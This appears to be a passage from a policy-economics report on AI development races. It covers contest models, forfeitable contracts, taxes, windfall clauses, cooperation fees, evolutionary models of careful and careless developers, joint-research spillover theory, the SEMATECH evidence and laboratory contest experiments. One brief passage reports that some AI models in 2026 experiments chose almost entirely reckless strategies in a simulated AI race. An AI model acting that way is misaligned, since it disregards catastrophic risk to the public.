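The repeated Tullock contest is a direct test of whether these policies help rivals cooperate. In a simple example, two equal firms compete for a prize of 100 in every round and agree to spend almost nothing. Without any policy, the critical discount factor is two thirds. This is the gain from cheating divided by the gap between a cheat's payoff and the payoff after the agreement collapses.

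| Policy | Each earns under the agreement | A cheat earns in the round when it cheats | Each earns after a collapse | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 30% tax on the prize | 35 | 70 | 17.5 | 0.67 |
| 25% tax on spending | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0.67 |
| Second prize of 40 for the loser | 70 | 100 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Subsidy of 20 for every firm, whatever it does | 70 | 120 | 45 | 0.67 |
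| Contract worth 20 that a cheat loses at once | 70 | 100 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Contract worth 20 that a cheat loses a round later | 70 | 120 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 40% tax on the prize, with the revenue going only to firms that comply | 50 | 60 | 15 | 0.22 |

*Own calculation, per round. In the last row, a cheat loses its share of the revenue at once.*

A tax on the prize reduces the gain from cheating, the value of the agreement and the loss from a collapse by the same proportion. A subsidy for every firm adds the same amount to the payoffs from cheating, from keeping the agreement and from a collapse. Neither policy changes whether a firm does better by cheating. A tax on spending reduces each firm's real effort after a collapse from 25 to 20, but the firm pays the other 5 in tax, so its profit is unchanged.

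A forfeitable contract is different because a firm receives it only while it complies with the agreement. The contract makes compliance more valuable without changing the payoff after the agreement collapses. If a firm loses the contract as soon as it cheats, it also gains less from cheating in that round. A contract worth 50 to each firm would then remove the temptation entirely, even for a firm that places no value on future payoffs.

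The government could do this more cheaply, as in the last row, by collecting 40 from each round's winner and giving 20 back to each firm that complied. While the agreement holds, the firms earn as much as they would without the tax, and the government pays only for administration. If a cheat keeps its share of the revenue until the next round, the critical discount factor is 0.46, still well below two thirds (own calculation).

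An ordinary tax can help sustain an agreement that sets a fixed limit on spending. Suppose two firms agree to spend 12.5 each, half of what they would spend without an agreement. The agreement holds only if their discount factor is at least 0.26. With a 30 percent tax on the prize, they would spend only 17.5 each without an agreement, so keeping to the limit requires a smaller cut and the minimum discount factor falls to 0.14 (own calculation).

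Conditional payments can also discourage firms from leaving an agreement and make an equal split acceptable to unequal rivals. In the five-firm contest, a firm that openly left could earn 25 per round instead of 20 if the others stayed together. A contract worth more than 5 to each member would make staying more profitable. In the two-firm contest where one firm gets three times as much out of each dollar, the stronger firm earns 56 by competing, so it refuses an equal split that gives it 50. If each firm also has a contract worth 20, both will accept that split as long as their discount factors are at least 0.69 (own calculations).

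### What the contracts would cost

The amounts in the table are profits, not revenues. If a company earns a margin of 10 percent on public work, it needs contracts worth 200, twice the value of the prize, to make a profit of 20. A government that wants a strong threat should therefore offer something that costs the company little to accept, such as cheap access to public computing power.

The cost of these contracts grows with the number of firms. Contracts worth 20 to each of five firms add up to the whole prize in every round. Even if a firm that cheats loses its contract at once, they lower the critical discount factor only from 0.83 to 0.63 (own calculation). The threat of losing a contract is also weak if the government can't do without the supplier. A defence ministry that depends on one company's models may not cut that company off for training its next model too quickly.

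Naudé and Dimitri cite two European procedures as templates for procurement, though not as evidence of how contractors behave in a race. In pre-commercial procurement, which the European Commission set out in 2007, a public buyer pays several firms to work on the same problem in stages and can drop some after each stage. In an innovation partnership, which EU law introduced in 2014, the buyer sets intermediate targets, pays in instalments and may end the contract after any stage.

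Both procedures could fit a forfeitable contract quite well. The buyer could make the next instalment conditional on outside inspections or a limit on training runs. If instalments instead depend on technical progress, the contract pays firms to go faster.

### Sanctions and rewards for safe developers

The contract calculations assume that firms work out their best strategy in advance, while evolutionary models assume that developers copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers drawn from a large population. A developer that takes precautions pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them pays nothing and moves faster, at speed s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

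When the final prize matters far more than income along the way, two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones. Careful development is better for the pair only if (1 − p)s is less than 1. But carelessness can spread even when this condition holds, because a careless developer paired with a careful one takes the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two types, careless developers earn 3s(1 − p) times as much as careful ones.

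With s = 1.5, careful development is better for developers as a group when p is above 33 percent, but it spreads only when p is above 78 percent. Rules can help when p is between those values. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues consider a strict rule harmful because it slows useful innovation. They count only the developers' payoffs, so their judgement doesn't mean the public should accept a one-in-three chance of disaster.

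A developer that starts carefully and then copies its rival's last move does no better in a short race, because a careless rival is already ahead after one round. This strategy works in a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize. That fits the earlier result that retaliation fails when one victory ends the contest.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add punishments and rewards that change a developer's speed. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but loses some of its own speed. Such punishment reduces carelessness in the middle range of danger, even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. If it slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking where the danger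 is low.

Rewards work only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. In one example, a careful developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to give another careful developer 3. Developers that give such rewards can outcompete careless ones when p is above 44 percent instead of 78 percent (own calculation from the paper's formula). These developers rarely last, because other careful developers accept the help and give none, but they make it easier for careful development to spread.

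Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishments are stronger when the danger is clearly high. But the rewards in their model make careful developers faster, which could make things worse in Gan's model, where most of the danger comes from speed.

Penalties can also be limited to developers that have made a promise, as *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes. Two developers may agree to take precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If one then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it gains no advantage over the other developer, because the other then drops its precautions too.

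In simulations, openly careless developers prevail when the danger is low, and developers that sign and punish cheats prevail when it is in the lower part of the middle range. Nobody has to know the exact level of danger beforehand, which is an advantage over a general penalty. But if punishment is weak, developers start to sign without intending to comply. The forfeitable contract has the same weakness, since a firm will sign for the money and cheat if it expects to lose little.

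These models may fit frontier AI poorly. They describe populations of a hundred or more developers that gradually imitate each other, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) comes somewhat closer by giving a few developers many more connections than the rest. Careless development becomes less common in almost every case, and the paper suggests that rules aimed at the best-connected developers could influence everyone else. A government with a limited budget might then offer contracts only to the leading labs.

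Most models of AI races also assume that one winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that advanced AI may support several products side by side. That would weaken the case for heavy penalties and make steady income from contracts a better incentive.

### Sharing the winner's gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a pledge by AI firms to donate much of their profits if those profits become enormous. In the earlier example from Armstrong's model, pledging half the winnings raised the leader's safety from 0.30 to 0.48.

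Bova and colleagues also work out how large the pledge must be for full safety. If s is the leader's safety without a pledge and d is how bad the firms consider donations compared with a disaster, the winner has to give away a share of

(1 − s)/(1 − d·s)

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.4, that is about 80 percent. The leader would still gain by agreeing, because what it keeps and what it gives away are together worth a guaranteed 0.68 to it, compared with a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 1 without the pledge (own calculation).

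Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they must decide before anyone knows who is strongest, and the pledge covers all the winnings. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, two firms would sign if they considered donating the winnings at most 42 percent as bad as a disaster. For five firms, which face a more dangerous race, the limit rises to 67 percent (own calculation from the paper's formula). The choice of recipient therefore matters a good deal, because firms will pledge more to causes they like.

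Sharing has to go much further when a disaster would hurt everyone equally and firms choose only when to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* studies this case. Let V be the value of a working system, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss each player suffers in a disaster. If the loser receives a share S of the value, the two players expect

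Winner: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Loser: SπV − (1 − π)D

As before, the disaster term cancels out of the comparison. Suppose π is 0.6, I is 20 and D is 300. Without sharing, deploying first beats coming second once V exceeds 33, but deployment is worth its risks to the winner only when V exceeds 233. Between those values, firms rush to deploy at an expected loss. If the loser receives 30 percent, the range rises to 83–333. It disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 46 percent (own calculation). In this example, a small windfall clause would delay reckless deployment but wouldn't prevent it.

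Sharing the prize does not by itself make a repeated agreement more stable either. If the winner of each round in the Tullock contest must give 20 of its 100 to the loser, the critical discount factor remains two thirds, because sharing reduces both the gain from cheating and the loss from competing after a collapse. If a firm must still share in the round when it cheats, but the duty ends when the agreement collapses, the critical discount factor falls to 0.55 (own calculation). As with the tax, making the duty depend on the agreement matters more than the size of the transfer.

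Han and colleagues argue that their safety commitments need simpler legal arrangements than a windfall clause, since ordinary contracts could enforce them. A safety contract also takes effect during the race, whereas a firm's largest obligations under a windfall clause come after it has won.

### A fee on cooperation

Cooperation between developers can be dangerous. Labs that pool their chips, data and research results may avoid duplicated work but reach powerful AI sooner. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that arranges such deals and charges for the extra danger. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

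In the model, a deal between two labs raises their combined value by a factor k. Finding a suitable partner, agreeing terms and checking compliance are expensive for the labs. The regulator does this more cheaply and charges a fee. The two labs split both the gain and the fee equally, so they join voluntarily if the fee is less than both the total gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. The regulator spends the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

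The fee is

λe^(−λτ) · D · 2(k − 1)/μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes deployment safer, τ is the time left for that research, D is the damage from a disaster and μ is the rate at which the labs' technology grows in value. The first factor is how much each unit of research time would have improved safety, and the last is the safety research time lost to the deal.

Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, five years remain and a disaster would cost 1,000. Suppose also that the labs' technology grows in value by 50 percent a year and the deal adds 5 percent to its value. The deal then saves the two labs a combined 0.2 years, and the fee is 14.7. If each lab's technology is worth 100, the deal gains them 10 in total, which is less than the fee, so they won't go ahead. If each is worth 200, it gains them 20 and they will (own calculation). The formula counts the time saved by both labs, so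 the fee should be half as large if only the first deployment is dangerous.

The regulator punishes labs that go around it by excluding them from future deals. If one deal comes along per period, a lab stays loyal when its discount factor exceeds the ratio of the fee to the total gain, which is 0.74 in the example (own calculation). Access to future deals is another conditional benefit, and it works for the same reason as the forfeitable contract. But the calculation assumes an excluded lab loses all future cooperation. Two labs that have already found each other might keep cooperating in private and lose only their deals with others.

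What the regulator funds matters more than how much money it collects. Kapelko proves that the fund eventually closes the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss, as long as the research it pays for mostly improves safety. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and if this leakage exceeds a critical level, the fund can't outpace the leading lab, however many deals the regulator arranges. Even without leakage, doubling the number of deals may cut the time needed to close the range by only about 30 percent.

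The matchmaker also does not slow a lab that prefers to work alone. It makes one kind of cooperation less dangerous, but an agreement to hold back would need a separate penalty. The same problem arises with Naudé and Dimitri's recommendation that governments coordinate the search for general AI. If a joint project is faster than several separate ones, someone has to decide how to use the time saved.

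### Measuring safety, moving abroad and raising the prize

All of these policies depend on judging how safe a developer is. Naudé and Dimitri's friendliness score is simply a number that the government sets. A score given only after general AI exists comes too late for the cases that matter most, because a seriously hostile system may leave nobody able to collect the tax. If the government scores developers earlier, they will try to satisfy the test instead of making their systems safer.

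Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure the damage from a disaster or how much a given delay improves safety, and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon. The regulator would also have to measure how much each research project advances AI capabilities. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is a difficult case because people still dispute how much it adds to safety.

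Public criticism can supplement official tests. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses an evolutionary model in which press coverage damages the reputation of unsafe developers. Coverage can lead developers to act more safely, but not if the information is unreliable or if either obtaining it or developing AI safely costs too much.

A forfeitable contract can use a narrower test, because the buyer only has to check whether a firm kept specific promises about its training runs or inspections. Inspectors also don't have to catch every breach immediately. If they catch half of all breaches at once and the rest a round later, a contract worth 20 gives a critical discount factor of about 0.47 (own calculation). Promises about computing power are easier to check than a system's friendliness, but they cover only part of what makes a system dangerous.

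**Tax competition** could undo a national tax. In the example from Naudé and Dimitri's model, the stronger team's coefficient is 1.0 and its rival's is 0.8. If the rival is abroad and pays no tax, a home tax of more than about 17 percent lowers the stronger team's coefficient below the rival's. At 30 percent, the home team stops investing and the foreign team invests 0.8. The chance that somebody builds general AI falls only from 50 to 40 percent, and the winner is outside the taxing country's control (own calculation).

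Naudé and Dimitri agree that governments would ultimately have to coordinate their taxes, but they think the need is not acute because only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. Negotiation is simpler among a few countries, but if they are racing each other, each has a reason to keep its own tax low. Conditional contracts are less exposed to this problem because a company would lose a benefit by moving away.

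**Procurement can also enlarge the prize.** Governments do this when they promise to buy the most capable model. Suppose a government has 40 to spend in each round of the two-firm Tullock contest. If it promises the money to the winner, the prize rises from 100 to 140. Each firm then spends 35 instead of 25 when there is no agreement, and the critical discount factor remains two thirds. If the government instead offers each firm a contract worth 20 that depends on restraint, the critical discount factor falls to 0.40 (own calculation).

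Patents raise the prize in a similar way. Naudé and Dimitri want to amend patent law because a firm with the first general AI might use it to make and patent many more inventions. Limiting those patents would reduce the prize without the government having to tax a powerful winner. Like a uniform tax, a limit would make the race smaller but give no firm an extra reason to keep an agreement.

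## The case against cooperation: when joint research suppresses useful work

The case for restraining developers assumes that they spend too much, but critics reply that much of the spending is useful. Firms that race to build a better product lower prices and give their rivals ideas to build on. If the firms agreed to ease off, the public could lose these benefits, along with discoveries that the extra research might have produced.

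Such an agreement also suits companies that are already ahead, because they no longer have to spend money defending their position. Much of the evidence on this comes from the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States relaxed its antitrust rules so that competing firms could do research together and catch up with Japan.

### How leaks between firms change the answer

A firm's research usually also benefits rivals that don't pay for it, an effect called a spillover. Spillovers are central to the standard model of joint research, from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In the model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β, which ranges from 0 (no spillover) to 1 (full spillover).

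Let xᵢ be the firm's own research and xⱼ its rival's. The firm then produces

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, A is the unit cost before any research, and b is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more.

The last term shows how a rival's research affects the firm. Some of the research leaks and lowers the firm's own costs, but it also lowers the rival's costs, which hurts the firm. A cut in the firm's own cost affects its output twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's, so the net effect is 2β − 1. The firm gains from its rival's research if β is above one half and loses if β is below it.

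A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its research does to its rival. If the two set their budgets together, they take this into account, so they do more research when it helps the other firm and less when it hurts. With γ for how steeply the cost of research rises, each firm does the following amount:

Separate budgets: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint budgets: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

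The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and the two are equal when β is one half.

| Spillover, β | Research per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budgets | Price, separate budgets | Price, joint budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 112 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 111 | 111 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 112 | 96 |

*Own calculation from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas, with a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2.*

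Joint budgets raise each firm's profit by about 7 percent both when β is 0.2 and when it is 0.8 (own calculation). The firms would therefore want to cooperate in both cases, even though customers pay more in one and less in the other. So a company's support for joint research is no evidence that the public would benefit.

If the firms also agree on how much to sell, they may do even more research but charge higher prices. With spillovers (β) at 0.8, each firm does 37.8 units of research, but the price is 116, compared with 112 under full competition (own calculation). When spillovers are 0.4 or less, firms that compete on both research and output come closest to the efficient amount of research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), a short erratum, corrected the original article, which had reversed this ranking.

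Even competing firms do too little research in this model, because they ignore what customers gain from lower prices. This result is almost the reverse of the Tullock contest's, partly because the model leaves out duplication. Whatever leaks from one firm adds to what the other has found, so the two never make the same discovery.

### Shared laboratories and shared budgets

Firms can also pool everything they learn. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that if firms do this but each still sets its own research budget, technology improves less and prices are higher than if they had worked apart. If they also set their budgets jointly, the combined gain to firms and customers is the highest of the arrangements compared. This holds when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and in most cases when they compete on price.

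Setting β to 1 in the earlier formulas gives a similar pattern. When the two firms with a spillover of 0.2 work apart, research lowers each firm's unit cost by 31.6. If they share everything but set their budgets separately, the reduction falls to 28.6, because neither can gain an advantage over the other and each can use the other's research for free. If they also set their budgets jointly, it rises to 80 (own calculation). A promise to publish all findings could therefore reduce research unless the firms also committed to funding it.

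Unlike the previous two models, *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) lets firms choose which ideas to work on. In its model, only one of many possible approaches leads to the innovation, nobody knows which, and competing firms fund some of the same approaches.

Suppose exactly one of ten approaches will work, all ten are equally likely and cost the same, and two firms fund five each, three of them in common. They cover seven approaches, so the chance that at least one firm succeeds is 70 percent. Together they could fund those seven once each and save 30 percent of the cost. They could spend the savings on the other three approaches and be certain to succeed, or they could fund only six, save 40 percent and accept a lower chance (own calculation). An outsider can't tell from total spending whether the venture has made success more likely.

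The effect of a joint venture depends partly on how much each firm would gain from being the only one with the innovation. Suppose each firm earns 10 if neither has it and 18 if both do. If a sole innovator would earn 25, sharing costs it 7, which is less than the 8 each firm gains when both improve. Brunner and colleagues show that a joint venture makes innovation more likely in such a case. If a sole innovator would earn 30, sharing costs it 12, and a venture with easy access to money would fund fewer approaches than the two rivals. It might still fund more if borrowing were expensive enough, because the money it saved by avoiding duplicates could pay for other approaches without a loan.

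Some ventures that make innovation less likely are still profitable, because the firms save so much on research. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, also question whether a single industry-wide venture is best, even when it shares all its results.

### What SEMATECH did to research budgets

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH while they were losing ground to Japanese producers. The US Defense Department paid up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Members also sent engineers to a shared facility in Texas. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods, sold no chips and left its members free to do as much of their own research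 as they liked.

Some of SEMATECH's rules favoured established firms. The minimum fee was hardest on companies with sales below $100 million, and some small firms said they couldn't afford to join. Until late 1991, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members.

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of why firms joined. Members' total research spending should have gone up if they wanted to commit one another to research that would benefit them all, and down if they wanted to stop repeating each other's work.

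The data covered the years 1970 to 1993 and 71 firms, six of which had been members of SEMATECH. The comparison controlled for each firm's usual level of research, its spending the year before, its age and industry conditions each year. Membership reduced a firm's research spending, including its SEMATECH dues, by about 1.4 percent of its sales. For all members combined, the reduction in 1991 was roughly $300 million, which Irwin and Klenow put at 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

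Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before SEMATECH to 11.4 percent afterwards, while other firms' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The estimate measures how much more members would have spent if they had followed the other firms' trend.

### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH members had saved money by sharing research. If one joint project replaces the same project at several companies, they spend less and learn just as much. But members would also have spent less if they had put less effort into research, and we can't tell from research budgets alone which happened.

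Profits don't settle the matter either. SEMATECH members' returns rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other firms, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model shows that profits can rise when firms agree to cut back on useful research. The increase is also several times the estimated saving on research, so something else probably contributed. Productivity would be better evidence, since a firm that had given up useful research should eventually fall behind, but productivity varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether SEMATECH had affected it.

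The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In one version the reduction shrank from about 1 percent of sales to almost nothing, while in another it stayed at 1.5 percent. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. After adding 46 companies and five more years of data, they still got very imprecise estimates. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but that the reason cannot be inferred from this result.

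Flamm and Wang also show how sharing can increase research. Suppose each of two firms must spend 60 on groundwork and 50 on its own product, which would bring in 100. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends 80 and earns a profit of 20 (own calculation). Joint research then raises total spending from zero to 160.

After government funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, its member companies contributed more than they had before. This is the best evidence that the research was worth the money to them, though not necessarily to their customers.

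SEMATECH is also an imperfect precedent for an agreement to slow down, since it never limited anyone's research. Members that spent less chose to do so. A binding limit on AI training could stop a project that a company still thought worthwhile, so the loss to innovation could be larger than any at SEMATECH.

The more recent *R&D Spillovers Through RJV Cooperation*, by Banalestanol, Duso and colleagues, finds that partners in joint ventures spend less on research when their technologies are close. This finding has the same ambiguity, because such firms have the most work to duplicate but may also be the rivals with the most to gain from reducing their research together.

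### When research partners stop competing

Managers who meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of this in the market shares of firms that joined research ventures in the United States. Partners that only use their research to cut costs should sell more and gain market share, while partners that collude to raise prices should sell less and lose share to firms outside the venture.

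The 2010 working-paper version covers ventures that firms registered between 1985 and 1999. Joining a venture without direct competitors raised a firm's market share by 3.4 percentage points over three years. For ventures between competitors, the result depended on how many of its rivals a firm met across all its ventures. Firms that met few rivals saw no clear change, but the quarter that met the most lost 2.8 points. Duso and colleagues estimate that losses begin when a firm's ventures together include about 18 percent of its direct competitors.

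Large ventures might also lose market share because they are hard to manage. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at ventures among firms that don't compete. The medium-sized and large ones gained market share, so size alone is unlikely to explain the losses.

A later study uses a 1993 reform by the US Department of Justice, which made it easier for the first company to confess to price-fixing to escape punishment. Collusion became riskier because any partner might confess, but joint research was as useful as before. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the reform should not have affected their decisions to join.

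Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, estimates that making it easier for firms to confess to collusion reduced the probability of joining a research venture by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent in telecommunications and 33 percent in petroleum refining. The estimates vary widely with how one defines a market (from 21 to 90 percent for computers and semiconductors), and all three industries had a history of antitrust cases. Even so, this is stronger evidence of collusion than a change in market share, because it is harder to think of an innocent reason for a firm to avoid joint research when confessing becomes easier.

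Neither result means that most joint research is a cover for price-fixing, since a firm may join mainly for the research, with the chance to collude only tipping its decision. The market-share test would also be a poor guide to an agreement among AI developers, because companies that slowed down for safety would lose customers to those that didn't, just as colluding companies would.

### Duplicate training runs and useful parallel attempts

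D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum suggests that general research leaks more than development work close to a product. The same may be true in AI, where a published method for finding flaws in models can help every developer, but a company can try to keep the details of its latest training run secret. If so, under the spillover model, joint budgets would increase safety research and reduce work on secret capabilities. A critic who cares only about innovation would object to the reduction, but people who worry about a race would want both changes.

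If rivals can quickly copy new capabilities, spillovers from capabilities work would also be large. By the same logic, developers that set budgets together would then do more of that work. Kapelko's proposed fee on cooperation addresses this danger.

Whether a second, similar training run is wasteful depends on what it adds. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, each lab that tries has a 30 percent chance of making it, and each attempt costs 10. A second lab raises the chance that someone succeeds from 30 to 51 percent, which is worth 21, more than twice its cost. A fourth attempt adds just over 10, and a fifth adds only about 7. But if successful labs have equal chances of winning the whole prize, nine labs will enter, because each still expects to earn slightly more than it spends.

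On those numbers, five of the nine attempts are wasteful. But if the discovery is worth 300 to society and the winner still gets only 100, seven attempts are worthwhile. If it is worth 600, all nine are (own calculations). An agreement to cut attempts from nine to four would then remove useful work, even though every lab would be right to complain about the cost of racing.

The calculation also assumes that the labs succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same method and it doesn't work, nine attempts are no better than one. Two runs are more likely to be useful parallel attempts when they differ in data, design or training method, because one may then succeed where the other fails. They are closer to duplicates if the second lab would have cancelled its run given access to the first lab's results at a fair price.

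A training run that teaches researchers nothing new can still help customers by producing a second model that competes with the first. Cancelling it would save computing power but might leave one company free to charge what it liked.

The largest developers' capital spending doesn't show which of these cases applies, because their data centres also serve customers, and two companies may each need one even if they never repeat each other's research. To measure the waste, an inspector would need to know how much computing power each lab spent on experiments that another had already done. Neither the total budget nor its growth shows this, so anyone who calls the whole sum either duplicated or productive is guessing.

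### Weighing lost innovation against danger

None of these models of joint research includes the possibility of a disaster. In them, the gains from research are lower prices and new products, and more research is better if it produces enough of them. If research is also dangerous, a useful and original project may still not be worth doing yet.

In Gan's scenario, a common rule on research lengthens the critical period by 51 months but raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 96 percent. If people discount future benefits at 5 percent a year, the delay reduces the value of AI by about 19 percent, but its expected value still roughly triples because catastrophe is less likely (own calculation).

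The same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion for someone who thinks the danger is much smaller. If racing carries a 10 percent risk and a disaster would destroy only AI's own benefits, the same delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. It becomes worthwhile if a disaster would also destroy other things worth at least nine tenths as much as those benefits. A catastrophe that killed most people would easily meet that condition, but one that only bankrupted the industry might not. A one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10 to about 5 percent, even if a disaster would destroy nothing beyond AI's benefits (own calculations).

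The danger justifies only restrictions that reduce it. Developers can agree to limit their riskiest training runs without also agreeing on prices, dividing up customers or keeping newcomers out, and antitrust authorities have good reason to insist on this. But such cooperation may be hard to keep separate from collusion. In the earlier five-firm contest, a pact benefited its members only if at least four firms joined. Each member would then deal regularly with at least three quarters of its competitors, far above the 18 percent at which Duso and colleagues begin to find signs of collusion.

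## Do people and AI models hold back in experimental contests?

The arguments so far assume that decision-makers know their interests and act on them. Economists test this by paying volunteers to compete for small prizes. The volunteers usually spend more than the theory predicts, and expecting to meet the same rival again restrains them only somewhat. In two studies from 2026, people and AI models played a simplified race to develop AI. People took risks more than half the time, while the models ranged from very cautious to almost entirely reckless.

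### Overspending in the laboratory

In a two-player Tullock contest with a prize of 120, each player spends 30 in equilibrium. A player who spends 50 would earn more on average by cutting back to 30, whatever the rival spends (own calculation).

Average spending exceeds the equilibrium in almost every contest experiment, according to surveys by Roman Sheremeta (2013) and by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015), cited in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018). A sizeable share of players choose amounts that could never be their best choice. Some of them are probably confused, and others may value winning for its own sake.

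How much people spend also depends on what they know about their rivals. When players divide the prize in proportion to their spending, those who see what their rivals spend and earn end up spending about 20 percent more than the equilibrium amount, partly because they imitate each other. Those who see only their own results spend close to the equilibrium amount. When a lottery picks a single winner, seeing rivals' spending and earnings lowers spending. So making spending visible helps firms catch cheats, but it could also encourage them to copy the biggest spender.

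### Does a longer future help?

Brookins and colleagues recruited 240 people to play repeated contests in pairs. The prize in each round was 120 units, worth $4.80. After each round both players saw what the other had spent, and in most sessions the computer then decided at random whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was either 80 percent, for an average of five rounds, or 50 percent, for an average of two. In the remaining sessions the game had a fixed length of either five or two rounds, which the players knew in advance. Each person played ten games, with a new partner each time.

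The chance of another round acts as the discount factor. Because players could spend only whole units, an agreement to spend nothing required a discount factor of at least about 0.66, so a pair could sustain it at 0.8 but not at 0.5.

In this first version of the study, people spent about the same in longer and shorter games, and a random ending made them no more cooperative than a fixed one. The published article, *Indefinitely repeated contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2021), replaced all the data, using clearer instructions, better procedures and a sample of about 360 people, 50% larger than before. In the new data, people spent less when they expected a longer game, though the effect weakened as they gained experience. They also spent less when the ending was random than when they knew which round would be last, as the theory predicts.

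The later results are better evidence, but the effect is not very strong, since it appears only with clearer instructions and then weakens with practice. Comparing the two discount factors is also a weaker test than it seems, because the theory allows very large spending cuts at both. At a discount factor of 0.5, a pair can't sustain an agreement to spend nothing, but it can sustain one to spend 4 each instead of 30 (own calculation from Brookins and Jindapon's formula).

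The published article also compares contests with a single winner to contests in which players divide the prize. The equilibrium is the same in both, but people cooperated less when they divided the prize, at least in the longer games. If AI companies are competing for shares of a market rather than one decisive victory, they may find it harder to hold back than the formulas imply.

Brookins and Jindapon ran a similar experiment with groups of four, and presented preliminary results from 92 people in 2024. The prize was again 120, so in theory each player would spend 22.5 in a one-off contest. Players with an 80 percent chance of another round spent about 11 units less than those with a 50 percent chance. The gap narrowed with practice here too. In the opening round of the first game, players with the 80 percent chance spent about 38 and the others about 52. By the tenth game, they spent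 about 19 and 26 (own calculation from the fitted lines). In theory, groups with the 80 percent chance could barely have sustained an agreement to spend nothing, but they ended only slightly below the one-off level.

### When the last winner has an advantage

The contests in these experiments start over each round, but a company that wins one generation of AI usually enters the next with better models and more customers. *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage* (Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon, 2024) tested how such a lead affects spending. Eighty people played in pairs for a prize of 1,000 units, worth $10, and each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. For half of the players, 60% of the winner's spending in each round carried over to the next, where it counted towards their chance of winning again.

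Without this advantage, players spent an average of 334 each, compared with an equilibrium of 250. Deck and colleagues note that people usually overspend by even more in one-off contests, so repetition may have reduced the overspending. But the players were still far from cooperating. They earned about 166 each per round, while a pair that spent nothing would have earned 500 each.

Overspending should make an agreement easier to keep, because players lose more if it collapses. If both players expect to earn 166 after a collapse instead of 250, the critical discount factor falls from 0.67 to 0.60 (own calculation). The players' discount factor was 0.83, well above both values, so they were patient enough to hold back. They didn't hold back, even though they had plenty to gain from it.

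Giving the previous winner an advantage greatly increased overspending. In theory, it should have lowered a pair's total spending from 500 to about 452. But pairs spent about 957 per round in the first two games and 1,038 in the last two, which is more than the prize was worth. In this case, overspending grew with practice. Deck and colleagues found that a large carried-over lead discouraged challengers, while incumbents retaliated against challengers who spent heavily.

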